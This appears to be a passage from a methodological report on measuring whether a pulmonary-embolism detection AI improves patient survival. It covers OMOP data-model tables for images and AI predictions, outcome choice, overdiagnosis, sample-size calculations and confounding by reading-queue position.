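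θ = Σ(θᵢ / sᵢ²) / Σ(1 / sᵢ²)

If one hospital reports a fall of 0.5 percentage points with a standard error of 0.5, and another a fall of 0.1 points with a standard error of 1, the first estimate gets four times the weight of the second. The combined estimate is a fall of 0.42 points with a standard error of 0.45, which is too imprecise to rule out no effect. This formula assumes that the true effect is the same everywhere, which is doubtful if only one hospital lets the tool reorder the queue.

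According to the OHDSI specification, before a hospital joins an OHDSI network study, it must run the Data Quality Dashboard, a program that makes more than 3,500 checks on the converted data.

### One CTPA patient in nine tables

An invented patient comes to an emergency department on the evening of 3 March 2022. After conversion to OMOP, her records might look like the rows below, although real rows mostly hold concept numbers instead of words.

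| OMOP table | Content of the row |
|---|---|
| Person | Patient 501, female, born 1961 |
| Visit | Emergency and inpatient stay, 3 March 21:10 to 8 March |
| Measurement | D-dimer (a blood test for clotting), 3 March 22:05, raised |
| Procedure | CTPA, 3 March 23:20, provider 77 |
| Note | Text of the radiology report, 4 March 00:45, provider 77 |
| Provider | Provider 77, radiologist |
| Condition | Pulmonary embolism, 4 March |
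| Drug exposure | Apixaban (an anticoagulant), ordered 4 March 01:10 |
| Death | No row |

Her patient number appears in every row except the provider's, and a visit number links the events of one stay. To find the outcome, a program looks up the CTPA, searches for an anticoagulant order after 23:20, and checks for a death by 2 April. It finds the apixaban order but no death, so it sets Y, the indicator of death within 30 days, to 0.

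The condition row may come from a billing code entered after the patient went home, so it is not a reliable record of what the radiologist concluded. Researchers who want the radiologist's own diagnosis have to extract it from the note, as Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues did.

OMOP stores the scan as a single row in the procedure table. Park and colleagues point out that an entry such as "brain MRI" is enough for scheduling and billing but doesn't identify the type of MRI. For the CTPA, the row shows that the scan took place, when, and under which provider. It has no fields for the scanner, the slice thickness, where the images are stored, or an AI prediction.

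### Two more tables for images

Those details are in the image files, which almost all hospitals store in a format called DICOM. Each file contains an image and a header with fields such as the scanner's manufacturer. One examination is called a study, and it consists of one or more series of images. A CTPA study might have one series of thick slices and another of thin slices made from the same scan.

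The first attempt to bring this information into OMOP was a radiology extension called R-CDM, published in 2022. It connected OMOP to the DICOM headers but had no place for what a person or an algorithm found in the images. The OHDSI imaging working group has since expanded it into the medical imaging extension, MI-CDM, which adds two tables and also covers other specialties, such as pathology and ophthalmology.

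The Image_occurrence table has one row for each series. Each row holds the scan type, body part, study and series identifiers, and an address for retrieving the images, which stay in the hospital's archive. It also links to the matching row in the procedure table.

The Image_feature table has one row for each property or finding that comes from the images. The value goes into an ordinary OMOP table, usually the measurement table, so that existing software can find it. The Image_feature row links that value to the image series. According to the working group's OHDSI field definitions, a type code shows the method that produced the value, such as a machine learning algorithm. Two other fields hold the algorithm's name and the time it ran.

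Suppose the AI tool processes patient 501's scan at 23:26 and predicts an embolism. The hospital adds a measurement row with the value "positive", and an Image_feature row that points to this measurement and to the series the tool analysed. The Image_feature row has the type "machine learning algorithm", and its algorithm field might contain "PE detector 3.2". A researcher can select all patients with a positive prediction and find their drug orders and deaths in the same database.

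The extension's developers wanted to follow lung nodules over time, and their design fits that task better than it fits a prediction about a whole scan. In *Development of the Medical Imaging Extension for OMOP-CDM*, Malik, Jeon and colleagues illustrate an early version with a patient who has several nodules, each with its own size, location and density. Grouping those properties by nodule is important for that patient, but an embolism tool that returns a single yes or no has nothing to group. The extension also records images only down to the level of the series, so it has no standard field for the single key image that the embolism tool shows to the reader.

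Billing codes can also cause double counting. One of the three order codes in the embolism study covers the chest, abdomen and pelvis, and a hospital may bill such an examination under several procedure codes even though it produced one series of images. If an analyst joins the procedure table to the image table without allowing for this, the same scan can appear more than once.

The two tables also need codes for what goes into them. In *Breaking data silos*, Park and colleagues turned the DICOM standard's terms into OMOP concepts, adding 5,183 attributes, such as slice thickness, and 3,628 coded values, such as the names of body parts. Hospitals have to load these custom concepts themselves. One of the working group's aims for 2026 was to add them to OHDSI's official vocabulary, but DICOM is not on the list of refreshed vocabularies in OHDSI's *August 2026 release community call 1* (2026).

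### Alzheimer's and lung cancer data

Park and colleagues tested their codes on 545 brain imaging studies (4,756 series) from a long-running Alzheimer's research project. They stored 283,948 of the 691,224 header values they collected (41%), leaving out empty fields and almost all free text. They then searched the database for patients with a particular kind of MRI and found 252. The clinical records came from research files that stood in for hospital records, so the test conditions were favourable.

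Park, Sippel Schmidt and colleagues later ran a larger test at Johns Hopkins, described in *Real-World Implementation of the Medical Imaging CDM*. They loaded 999,972 series from 108,250 patients, which produced almost 74 million header values, or about 74 per series. At the same rate, the 117,063 scans in the embolism study would produce about 28 million. A study of AI needs only a few header fields, mainly the scanner's make, model and software version and the slice thickness, so a team can save a lot of storage by choosing the fields in advance.

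The Johns Hopkins team left out long text fields, such as the study description, and private fields, which manufacturers define themselves. This could be a problem for a CTPA study, because a technician's description may be the only sign of which series the AI analysed. Even the standard fields vary, and Park and colleagues note that manufacturers can put the body part in any of three places.

Neither project stored a clinical AI tool's predictions. The Johns Hopkins team used the database to find 13,924 patients with suitable brain scans and planned to run an algorithm on the scans to measure brain regions. The projects show that hospitals can load image headers on a large scale, but they provide little evidence on whether the fields for an algorithm's output work well in practice.

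*Integrating Clinical Data and Medical Imaging in Lung Cancer* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a different approach at Seoul National University Bundang Hospital. The team designed its own four tables for 282,098 imaging studies of patients with lung cancer. One table holds 48,536 entries for lesions that radiologists had marked and measured. The design works for the hospital's own research, but a program written for the two tables at Johns Hopkins would not run on these four, which is the kind of mismatch a common data model is meant to prevent.

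Analysts can also easily miscount images in the lung cancer tables, because the series table gives every property its own row. A series with eight known properties takes up eight rows. Ji and colleagues report 5,674,425 series, but their breakdown by type of scan adds up to about 717,000, so the larger figure is evidently the number of rows. The same mistake in one of their example analyses produces an average of 43 series per CT study, when the breakdown implies about six.

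The project's data passed all 44 quality rules, but the rules can miss errors. Some allow up to 5% of records to be wrong, so the data passed even though 202 studies had a series count that didn't match the series table. Another rule passes if outliers make up less than 5% of the data, but it defines outliers as values below the 1st or above the 99th percentile. No more than about 2% of values can lie outside those percentiles, so the rule cannot fail. A 5% tolerance is also far too high for AI predictions. In the embolism study, scans that only the AI called positive made up 1.7% of the total, so errors within that tolerance could outnumber them.

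Stanford has loaded many more images. Its Image_occurrence table held 38.5 million series from 199,004 patients in February 2026, according to its *OMOP Image Occurrence*. Stanford has also added its own link from each series to the clinical notes. The link is useful for finding the radiology report, but a program that relies on it would fail at hospitals without it.

### What a study of AI has to add

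The current version of the core model, 5.5, was released in 2026. OHDSI's release notes list seven new optional fields and three new tables. The new tables describe the vocabulary and the contents of drug packs, and none of the additions concerns images or AI. The additions that OHDSI (2026) proposed for this version did not include imaging tables either. The imaging tables remain an extension that each hospital can choose to install.

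| What the study needs | Core model 5.5 | Imaging extension | What the team must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI prediction | A general measurement or observation row | Connects the row to the images and the algorithm | Agreed codes for positive, negative and failed |
| Model version and threshold | No standard field | Algorithm field can include the version | A fixed way to write the version, and a field for the threshold |
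| Whether a reader saw the prediction | No standard field | No standard field | One row per display, with the reader and the time |
| Position in the reading queue | No standard field | No standard field | One row each time the scan enters, moves or leaves |
| Several readers per scan | One provider per procedure row | No further field for readers | One row per reader, with role, decision and time |
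| Runs that failed or never started | No standard field | No standard field | One row per attempt, with the reason |

Other OMOP users have noticed that it has no place for model versions. On OHDSI's forum, Laure asked in *Best practices for coupling OMOP with machine learning metadata for MLOps* whether a standard existed for storing predictions with the model version that produced them. The only person who replied offered to discuss methods and named no standard. Emory's *Best Practices for Coupling OMOP with Machine Learning Metadata* describes one workaround, storing predictions in the observation or measurement table under custom codes.

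A hospital can store readings of a scan by several readers with some effort. The preliminary reader and the signing reader can each have a note with their own provider number, if the hospital doesn't overwrite the preliminary text with the final version. In the German mammography programme, a scan can have two independent judgements and a consensus decision. A hospital could store these as three measurement rows with different provider numbers, but without a code to distinguish them, a program could mistake the consensus decision for a third independent reading.

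Hospitals can add their own tables to an OMOP database, although OHDSI warns that its tools don't recognise them. For a study of AI at several hospitals, three small tables would be a sensible minimum, recording when the tool ran, when its predictions were displayed and when scans moved in the queue. Each row would include the ID of the scan's procedure record. The hospitals would have to agree on the column names and codes before any of them loads data, or the analysis program would have to be rewritten for every site.

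Failed runs need particular care because analysts normally assume that an event with no record in an OMOP database did not happen. Under this closed-world assumption, a patient with no row for a heart attack is treated as not having had one. The assumption works badly for AI predictions because, if a hospital stores only the positive ones, a scan that the tool cleared looks the same as one it never processed.

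amartel, in *Using OMOP to capture EHR data for both AI and observational research*, raised the same problem for radiology and pathology, where it is important to know that somebody looked for a disease and didn't find it. Another forum member defended the convention. Negative findings are rarely complete, they usually have no date, and storing them would mean rewriting many existing tools. These are good reasons not to record every illness that a patient doesn't have. They have less force for an AI tool, which produces a result for each scan it processes, at a known time.

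OHDSI's August 2026 vocabulary represents a cancer feature, such as cancer in nearby lymph nodes, as a measurement with a separate value for positive, negative or equivocal. Hospitals could store an embolism prediction the same way, with "failed" as an additional value. Programs that count every row as a positive finding would still miscount these predictions, so the study's own program has to read the value.

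### What conversion loses

OHDSI's *The Common Data Model* explains that each OMOP record stores the original local code beside the standard one. However, a shared program has to search by the standard code, which may be broader. If a hospital maps its embolism order code to "CT angiography of the chest", the program will also find scans ordered for a suspected tear in the aorta. These patients have different risks, and the embolism tool may never process their scans.

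The embolism study avoided this by using local order codes, which would match no orders at another hospital. In a network study, each hospital can supply a list of its local codes for suspected embolism for the program to read. Somebody at each hospital then has to check what doctors actually order under those codes.

Matches between codes can be wrong. The August 2026 release corrected one that linked an American diagnosis code for fertility testing to a service for artificial eyes. The same release also moved spirometry, a breathing test, between the measurement and procedure tables, and OHDSI advised users to check their patient selections. A hospital that updates its vocabulary in the same month as it introduces an AI tool could see a sudden change in recorded illness that neither the patients nor the tool caused. Version 5.5 helps a little, because one of its new tables has fields for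 who or what made a match, who reviewed it and how confident they were.

Times can lose precision too. Under the OHDSI specification for version 5.4, hospitals enter midnight for a visit with no recorded time. If a hospital does the same with drug orders, patient 501's apixaban order moves from 01:10 to 00:00 on 4 March, before the report at 00:45. The doctor then appears to have treated her on suspicion, when the report actually led to the order. A large number of orders at exactly midnight is a sign of this problem.

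To protect privacy, Stanford randomly shifts ("jitters") the dates and times of procedures in its *procedure_occurrence* table before researchers receive them. A study of turnaround time therefore has to establish whether the timestamps for the scan, the report and the AI log were all shifted by the same amount.

Converting records to OMOP can remove an outcome. The specification allows hospitals to merge inpatient stays that are within a day of each other. If a patient goes home on an anticoagulant in the evening and returns the next morning with a serious bleed, the two stays may be merged, and a program that counts readmissions will then miss the return.

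Deaths outside the hospital are a larger problem that begins before conversion. If patient 501 dies at home on 20 March and nobody informs the hospital, she has no death row and the program records that she survived. OMOP has a partial safeguard called the observation period, the span in which a missing record can count as evidence that nothing happened. But hospital records usually have no natural end date, so many hospitals end the period at the patient's last recorded event. For patient 501 that is her discharge on 8 March, only five days after the scan, so her 30-day outcome is strictly unknown.

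Dropping every patient whose observation period ends too early would create a new bias. It would remove people who died at home, but also people who recovered and had no reason to return. The study would keep only patients who died in hospital or survived long enough to come back.

Linking the records to a national or regional death registry is a better solution, if the hospitals handle registry deaths in the same way. The OHDSI specification allows events outside the observation period, but University College London Hospitals' *Data Model Conventions* do not allow data after the period ends. A registry death two weeks after the last hospital contact could therefore be counted at one hospital and left out at another, unless the second hospital extends the period.

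The date a hospital links its records to a death registry can also distort a before-and-after comparison. Suppose 30-day mortality is 6% before an AI tool arrives and 5% afterwards, and the hospital learns of only 70% of deaths. The recorded rates are 4.2% and 3.5%, so the tool's benefit looks smaller than it is. If the hospital links to the registry in the same month it installs the tool, and then learns of every death, the recorded rates are 4.2% and 5%, and mortality appears to rise.

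### No network study so far

No multi-site study seems to have used OMOP to estimate how a deployed imaging AI tool affects patients. The embolism study covers eight sites, but they belong to one hospital system and share one OMOP database. Its published results describe how readers used the tool, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave estimating its causal effect on patients to future work.

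The imaging extension is probably too new to have been widely used. OHDSI's *2026 Medical Imaging OKRs* (2026), the working group's goals for the year, include "our very first Imaging Network Study" and ten hospitals using the extension. Both are in the lowest of three priority levels, "like to have". The top level, "must have", includes installation instructions, conversion rules and a training workshop.

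A first AI study could start without the full extension. Several hospitals that already use OMOP and have the same AI tool could each add a table that records, for each run of the tool, the ID of the scan's procedure row, the prediction, the model version and the time. Each hospital would return monthly counts of scans, failed runs, anticoagulant orders and deaths. The hospitals would still have to obtain the predictions from the vendor, including those for scans the tool did not flag.

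## Choosing outcomes and working out how large an effect is possible

Researchers who collect counts of anticoagulant orders and deaths from several hospitals still have to decide which count to use to answer their question. Most published studies of AI tools measure earlier steps, such as whether the reader agreed with the tool or how long the report took. All these measures fall in a sequence from the tool's output to the patient's survival, and an improvement in one doesn't guarantee an improvement in the next.

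| Measure | What an improvement shows | Why the next measure may not improve |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between AI and reader | They reach the same conclusion more often | Both can be wrong, or the reader may have been right without the tool |
| Accuracy | Reports match a reference standard more often | A correct report can still arrive late |
| Turnaround time | The report is ready sooner | The doctor may already have started treatment, or may not act on the report at once |
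| Treatment | More patients with a reported clot get an anticoagulant | Some of them didn't need it and can only be harmed |
| Complications | Fewer patients bleed or have another clot | Most complications are not fatal |
| Death | More patients survive, by whatever route | There is no further rung, but most deaths have other causes, which hide the tool's effect |

### High agreement at Northwell

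*AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) describes a study in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* of 32,501 CTPA scans at Northwell Health, an American hospital system. Over 18 months, Aidoc's embolism tool and the radiologists agreed on 97.8% of the scans.

High agreement is easy to reach when most scans are negative. The published percentages imply that Northwell's readers diagnosed an embolism in about one scan in ten, so a tool that called every scan negative would have agreed with them about 90% of the time. A tool that always matched the reader's unaided diagnosis would agree 100% of the time but would not prevent any missed clots.

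Northwell's readers also had the AI's help, so the 97.8% includes any scans on which a flag changed the reader's mind. In the American embolism rollout, readers rejected about 30% of flags in the first year and 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that readers may have learned when the tool was right, or may have started to accept its flags with less checking. Agreement rises either way, but patients benefit only if readers have learned when the tool is right.

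The Northwell team also had thoracic radiologists review every scan on which the AI and the reader disagreed. The radiologists agreed with the reader in 88.7% of these cases. When only the AI had found a clot, they agreed with it 14.4% of the time. This amounts to about 25 scans in the whole study on which the tool correctly flagged a clot and the reader still didn't report it. The tool's benefit depends more on how many clots readers reported only because of a flag, but nobody can calculate that number from these data without knowing what the readers would have reported unaided.

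Northwell's director of AI, Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, says readers working with the tool had a sensitivity of 99.2%. The experts reviewed only cases where the reader and the AI disagreed, so this figure leaves out every clot that both missed.

The same problem affects *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, which ran an AI tool on the stored scans of 3,316 patients and compared its output with the original reports. Of 717 patients with an embolism, the radiologists had missed 60 (8.4%) and the AI missed 23. Experts checked only the scans on which the AI and the reports disagreed, so all 60 embolisms counted as missed by radiologists were ones the AI had found. This design makes the AI appear to catch every embolism that radiologists miss. Health Imaging's *Commercially available AI tool detects 76% of PE that rads initially missed* describes a similar study of more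 than 1,200 scans with a less extreme result. In both studies, the AI ran after the radiologists had read the scans, so they had no chance to reject its flags.

### Follow-up scans as a biased check

A second scan may not show whether the reader or the AI was right about the first. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI prediction and looked for another CTPA within 30 days. When only the reader had diagnosed an embolism on the first scan, the reader and the AI both found none on 54% of the second scans. This does not necessarily mean that the readers had been wrong about half the time.

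But when the AI and the reader had both found a clot, which is the most certain kind of diagnosis, both found one again on only 36% of second scans. Most of those first diagnoses were probably correct, but the patients had presumably taken an anticoagulant since, and their bodies had had time to dissolve the clot. A reader who correctly overrules the AI and gets the patient treated can therefore look wrong on a second scan a few weeks later.

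The opposite error is possible when the reader rejects a flag. The patient usually goes home untreated, so an existing clot may remain or grow, and a new one may form. If the second scan is positive, the AI's flag on the first scan will look correct even if the clot formed after that scan.

The patients who return for a second scan are also unusual. Only 1,375 patients (3.8%) had one within 30 days. Doctors rarely repeat a CTPA on someone who has recovered, and patients who died had no second scan either. The published percentages imply that the comparison includes only 48 patients whose reader had overruled a negative prediction and 26 whose reader had rejected a flag. For 8 of those 26, both the reader and the AI found a clot on the second scan. That is 31% of the returning patients with a rejected flag, but less than 2% of all the roughly 500 patients with a rejected flag. The true share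 of rejected flags that were correct could lie anywhere between those figures, or outside that range if some of the clots were new or had dissolved.

Expert review of the original images, as at Northwell, avoids these problems because the images don't change with treatment. It works best if the experts don't know the reader's or the AI's findings and also review a random sample of scans on which neither found anything.

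### Faster reports and changed treatment

A tool can speed up reports without making them more accurate. *Study Shows Mixed Results with AI Software for PE Detection* (Hall, 2023) describes a prospective study in which AI triage significantly shortened the wait for CTPA scans that showed an embolism but did not significantly change accuracy.

How researchers define turnaround can determine whether they detect an effect. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured the time from the doctor's order to the diagnosis, which includes the wait for the scanner. This time varies so much that, for scans with a diagnosed embolism, their comparison of results before and after the rollout had a good chance of detecting a change only if it was about half an hour or more. Early alerts gained readers only a few minutes. Measuring from the scan's arrival in the reading queue would remove much of the irrelevant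 variation.

Researchers often infer that patients benefit from faster reports. In AuntMinnie's *AI improves diagnosis of acute PE, and thus patient care*, Ali Nabipoor of the University of Washington suggests that the time savings in his team's study may reduce deaths, because pulmonary embolism is urgent. This is plausible only for patients whose treatment waits for the report.

AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026) reports a Yale study that also measured what happened after the report. Michelle Li and colleagues compared 484 emergency patients with a serious embolism, some treated before their hospital introduced AI triage and some after. Reports took just over an hour in both periods, and neither the time to an anticoagulant nor the length of stay changed significantly. Reports took about half an hour by day and two hours by night, but patients' later breathing problems were no worse after night-time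 reports. Li concludes that reporting speed is probably not what limits recovery.

The study is too small to be conclusive, and the team had not validated its scale for breathing problems. Nobody died in either period, which is surprising in patients with such serious clots. This may be because the researchers could include only people who survived long enough to have their breathing scored. If so, the study could not detect lives saved by faster reports.

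"Patient outcomes" in a study's title may also mean something that happens before treatment. In *Assessment of the effect of a comprehensive chest radiograph deep learning model*, by Jones, Danaher and colleagues (2021), 11 Australian radiologists read 2,972 chest X-rays. Each radiologist first read the X-ray alone, then saw the AI's findings and answered questions on the screen. The radiologists recorded a significant change to the report in 92 cases (3.1%) and a possible change in the patient's management in 43 (1.4%). These 43 cases are the "patient outcomes" in the study's full title. The study did not systematically check whether doctors changed the treatment, whether the new finding was correct or whether the patient did better, although two lung lesions that the radiologists had missed turned out to be cancer.

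Reading first without the AI is a good design because it records what the radiologist would have decided without help. But each radiologist decided what counted as a significant change, and they seem to have applied different standards. Three of the 11 read a quarter of the X-rays but recorded 31 of the 43 management changes. Jones and colleagues think the true effect was larger, because radiologists may not admit every mistake. It could also be smaller, since nobody checked the changes and the readers knew the purpose of the study. The tool's maker funded the work and employed several of the researchers.

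### More diagnoses and fewer deaths per diagnosis

Even a count of deaths can mislead if researchers divide it by the number of patients diagnosed. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 emboli a year and 10 of those patients die. It then introduces a tool that finds 50 more clots, all too small to cause harm. The same 10 patients die, but the death rate among diagnosed patients falls from 10% to 6.7%. No patient lives longer because of the tool, and 50 more people take a drug that can cause bleeding.

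Something similar seems to have happened when CTPA itself replaced older tests. *Time Trends in Pulmonary Embolism in the United States* (Wiener, Schwartz and Woloshin, 2011) compared national figures for 1998, when the scan came into use, with those for 2006.

| United States | 1998 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Embolism diagnoses per 100,000 adults | 62.1 | 112.3 |
| Hospital deaths among diagnosed patients | 12.1% | 7.8% |
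| Deaths involving embolism per 100,000 adults | 12.3 | 11.9 |
| Probable complications of anticoagulants per 100,000 adults | 3.1 | 5.3 |

Diagnosed patients became much more likely to survive, but deaths in the whole population hardly fell. Wiener and colleagues attribute most of the pattern to overdiagnosis, or finding disease that would never have caused symptoms or death. Even if the scans caused the whole fall in deaths, doctors diagnosed 128 extra patients for each death avoided. Hospitals may also have recorded diagnoses more thoroughly over time, though this is unlikely to explain a near doubling in diagnoses. *Computed Tomography Angiography for Detection of Pulmonary Embolism in Western Australia* found a similar but weaker pattern in linked hospital records. CTPA use rose fivefold between 2003 and 2015 and embolism admissions rose by about a third, with no clear change in mortality.

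A randomised trial gives stronger evidence because its two groups are alike from the start. *When a test is too good* (Wiener, Schwartz and Woloshin) describes a trial that randomly assigned 1,417 patients to CT pulmonary angiography (CTPA) or to an older, less sensitive scan. CTPA found emboli in 19.2% of patients and the older scan in 14.2%, but 0.3% of each group died of an embolism or an unknown cause within three months. With so few deaths, the trial could have missed a small benefit.

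AI tools may extend this trend. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* compared scans from before and after a hospital introduced an AI tool, using only scans done for other reasons. The share of scans with a reported embolism rose from 0.35% to 0.63%. The share with clots in the segmental arteries, which are smaller branches, rose from 0.08% to 0.42%, accounting for the whole increase.

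Any average over diagnosed patients can shift in the same way. Petry and colleagues saw a shorter average hospital stay among embolism patients with AI triage. If the tool added mild cases to that group, the average could have fallen without anyone going home sooner. Researchers can avoid the problem by counting deaths or hospital days among everyone who had the scan, since the tool cannot change who is in that group once the scan is done.

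### One death in 2,000 scans

Counting everyone who had the scan has a cost. The tool changes the diagnosis of very few of them, so its effect on the average is tiny. The size of the effect depends on four numbers, and a reasonable starting point is to assume that:

- 10% of scanned patients have an embolism
- readers without AI miss 5% of emboli
- the tool leads readers to report half of the missed ones
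- treatment lowers the risk of death within 30 days from 30% to 10%.

The fall in mortality over all scans is then

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.0005,

or 0.05 percentage points. Out of 10,000 patients, 1,000 have an embolism, readers miss 50 and the tool rescues 25, of whom 5 survive because of it. That is one death prevented for every 2,000 scans.

Suppose 5.00% of patients die without the tool and 4.95% with it, rates close to those in the embolism study. The number of patients needed in each group is

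n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false positive result, and the 0.84 gives a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The answer is about 3 million patients per group. The embolism study had 42,028 patients after the rollout, so researchers would need about 70 hospital systems of that size.

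The formula also works in reverse. With the study's 42,612 patients before the rollout and 42,028 after it, the smallest difference that researchers could detect with 80% power is

2.8 × √[0.05 × 0.95 × (1/42,612 + 1/42,028)] ≈ 0.0042,

or 0.42 percentage points, more than eight times the expected effect. If such a study finds no significant change in mortality, the result is compatible with the expected benefit and also with a harm several times as large. The recorded rate actually rose by 0.79 points across the rollout, far too much for rescued or missed emboli to explain.

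These formulas treat patients as independent, but outcomes are clustered because patients at one hospital share its staff, winter infections and recording habits. If each site's true death rate typically drifts by half a percentage point in each period for reasons unrelated to the tool, the smallest detectable difference with eight equal-sized sites rises from 0.42 to about 0.8 percentage points. In the actual study, three sites supplied 75% of the scans, which makes the smallest detectable difference larger still. Adding more patients at the same eight sites would hardly help, because the drift would remain.

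The task is still hard under more optimistic assumptions. If readers miss 8.4% of emboli, as in the batch analysis, and the tool catches 76% of those, the effect grows to 0.13 points and the required sample falls to about 450,000 per group. The 76% figure assumes that readers reject no flags, although readers in the embolism study rejected about 16%.

The calculation also leaves out any benefit from faster treatment, which could help every patient with an embolism. If earlier treatment lowered their risk of death from 10% to 9.5%, mortality over all scans would fall by a further 0.05 percentage points. The Yale results give little reason to expect a benefit that large at a hospital that already reports these scans within an hour or two.

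### Why the 30% figure is probably too high

The weakest assumption is that treatment lowers the risk of death from 30% to 10%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues use similar figures, but the evidence for them is old. Adelstein and McNeil (1978) already cited an estimate of 30% mortality for undiagnosed patients and 8% for treated ones.

Barritt and Jordan (1960) ran a randomised trial in Bristol that gives a similar figure. They drew cards from envelopes to decide which patients would receive an anticoagulant. Of 19 untreated patients, 5 (26%) died of pulmonary embolism, while none of the 16 treated patients did. After these 35 patients, they treated everyone.

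The trial is good evidence that anticoagulants save lives in patients like those it studied, but those patients were very different from people whose clots a radiologist might miss today. CT did not exist, so doctors diagnosed an embolism from symptoms, X-rays and heart tracings, and the clot had to be large enough to produce those signs. Several of those who died also had another serious illness, such as cancer. With only 19 untreated patients, the true death rate could have been anywhere from about 9% to 51%, allowing for chance alone.

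*The Mortality of Untreated Pulmonary Embolism in Emergency Department Patients* (Calder, Herbert and Henderson, 2005) traced the usual mortality estimates of 26% to 30% to studies of hospital inpatients and autopsies, some from the 1940s. It found that fewer than 5% of patients well enough to walk around died after an untreated or missed embolism.

Readers probably miss small clots more often than large ones. In a news release quoted by Respiratory Therapy, Goldberg-Stein said that the AI and Northwell's readers agreed most often on acute and central emboli, the most dangerous kind. The clots for which an AI flag could change the report are therefore probably less dangerous than average.

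The smallest visible clots are called subsegmental, after the branches they block. Wiener and colleagues cite a review that included 65 patients who had only subsegmental clots and received no anticoagulant. None died or had another embolism within three months. Doctors had chosen whom to leave untreated, so these patients were probably at low risk. *Preferences Among Expert Physicians in Areas of Uncertainty in Venous Thromboembolism Management* cites a larger study, which followed 266 patients with subsegmental clots and no clot in the leg veins. Eight had another clot, and none was fatal.

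R V, Machur and colleagues (2026), in *Imaging Pulmonary Embolism in the Era of Subsegmental Clots*, found no randomised trial results showing whether treating subsegmental clots helps. They warn that a more sensitive AI could worsen overdiagnosis. They put the rate of major bleeding on anticoagulants at up to about 5% in some groups of patients.

If treatment lowers the risk of death for a typical patient with a rescued clot from 5% to 3%, and the other assumptions stay the same, the tool prevents one death in 20,000 scans. Detecting this effect would take about 300 million patients per group, more than 100 times the 2.6 million chest CT angiograms that American hospitals performed in 2007. If 5% of the newly treated patients had a major bleed, the tool would cause one for every 8,000 scans. Most of these bleeds would not be fatal, but they would outnumber the deaths prevented. The result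 would be much better if even a few of the rescued clots were large, so a study should record the size and position of every clot found only because of the tool.

### Making the effect easier to detect

One remedy is to leave out scans on which the tool could not have changed the diagnosis. All the rescued clots are among the flagged scans, which make up about 11% of the total. If researchers study only those, the expected effect grows from 0.05 percentage points to almost 0.5. Assuming that about 10% of flagged patients die, the study would need the flagged patients from about 600,000 scans per group, instead of all patients from 3 million.

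This requires silent predictions for the comparison group. The planned study in *Artificial intelligence to improve the detection and risk stratification* will obtain them by running the AI on scans from the 12 months before a hospital starts using it. The software version and threshold must be the same in both periods. The comparison leaves out any harm to patients whose scans the AI did not flag.

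Researchers should select scans by the AI's prediction and never by how the reader responded to it. Narrowing the group further, to scans that the AI flagged and the reader called negative, would create a false benefit because the tool changes who is in the group. Suppose that before the rollout the group contains 100 patients with a missed clot, of whom 10 die, and 100 with a false alarm, of whom 4 die. The death rate is 14 in 200, or 7%. After the rollout, readers accept the flags for 80 of the 100 real clots, and those patients leave the group. It now has 20 patients with a clot, of whom 2 die, and the same 100 with a false alarm, of whom 4 die. The death rate falls to 6 in 120, or 5%, even if treatment saved nobody.

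An outcome closer to the decision also makes the effect easier to detect. Under the starting assumptions, the tool raises the share of patients who receive an anticoagulant by 0.25 percentage points, say from 10% to 10.25%. Detecting that takes about 230,000 patients per group. But every extra prescription then counts as a success, including those for false alarms and harmless clots. Reporting major bleeds alongside prescriptions shows at least part of the harm.

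Counting only deaths from embolism excludes deaths that the tool could not have prevented, but the count depends on whether embolism was diagnosed. Doctors are more likely to write "pulmonary embolism" on a death certificate if a scan report has already diagnosed one, and Wiener and colleagues note that death certificates identify fewer than 40% of the embolism deaths found at autopsy. A tool that finds more clots could therefore raise the recorded number of embolism deaths while the true number falls. Counting deaths from any cause avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a diagnosis, although the total is harder to influence.

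Another option is to count emboli that doctors discover within 30 days of a negative report. The close equivalent in breast screening is interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds and were the main outcome of the Swedish MASAI trial of AI. They are useful there because few screened women have cancer and deaths may occur many years later. For emboli, the count depends on which patients return for another scan, and an AI tool that reads the second scan may find clots that doctors would previously have missed.

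Pooling data from many hospitals is the only remedy that keeps death from any cause as the outcome and every scanned patient in the analysis. It reduces random error but not bias, which matters more as the expected effect gets smaller. In the embolism study, patients after the rollout were on average 0.7 years older than those before it. If each year of age adds 0.15 percentage points to the risk of death within 30 days, that difference alone raises mortality by about 0.1 points, twice the tool's possible benefit. With 3 million patients per group and no adjustment for age, researchers would find a statistically significant increase in mortality even if the tool reduced it by that amount.

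## How position in the reading queue affects the comparison

Researchers can safely adjust for a patient's age because the AI tool doesn't affect it, but the tool can change a scan's position in the reading queue. A scan's initial position depends mainly on how urgent the case seems, so it may confound the comparison. If the AI then flags the scan and moves it up, the new position is a result of the tool and one of the ways the tool can help the patient. Researchers should therefore adjust for the position before the AI acts, but not for the position afterwards.

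### Why fast reading can look harmful

Sicker patients are more likely to die, and they also tend to get faster reports, because doctors mark their orders as urgent and readers open those scans first. Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 unstable patients, of whom 10% die, and 1,000 stable patients, of whom 2% die. Suppose also that report speed has no effect on survival.

| | Opened within half an hour | Opened later |
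|---|---|---|
| Unstable patients | 800 scans, 80 deaths | 200 scans, 20 deaths |
| Stable patients | 200 scans, 4 deaths | 800 scans, 16 deaths |
| All patients | 1,000 scans, 84 deaths | 1,000 scans, 36 deaths |

Mortality is the same after fast and slow readings when researchers compare unstable patients only with other unstable patients, and stable with stable. When they compare all patients together, mortality is 8.4% after a fast reading and 3.6% after a slow one.

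The hour of the scan causes a similar problem. Waits depend on how many scans arrive and how many readers are on duty, but the patients also change over the day. In the American embolism study, 83% of scans between 11 pm and 7 am came from emergency departments, compared with 68% between 3 pm and 11 pm. Comparing night and evening scans therefore mixes the effect of waiting with differences in the patients, the care available and the readers on shift.

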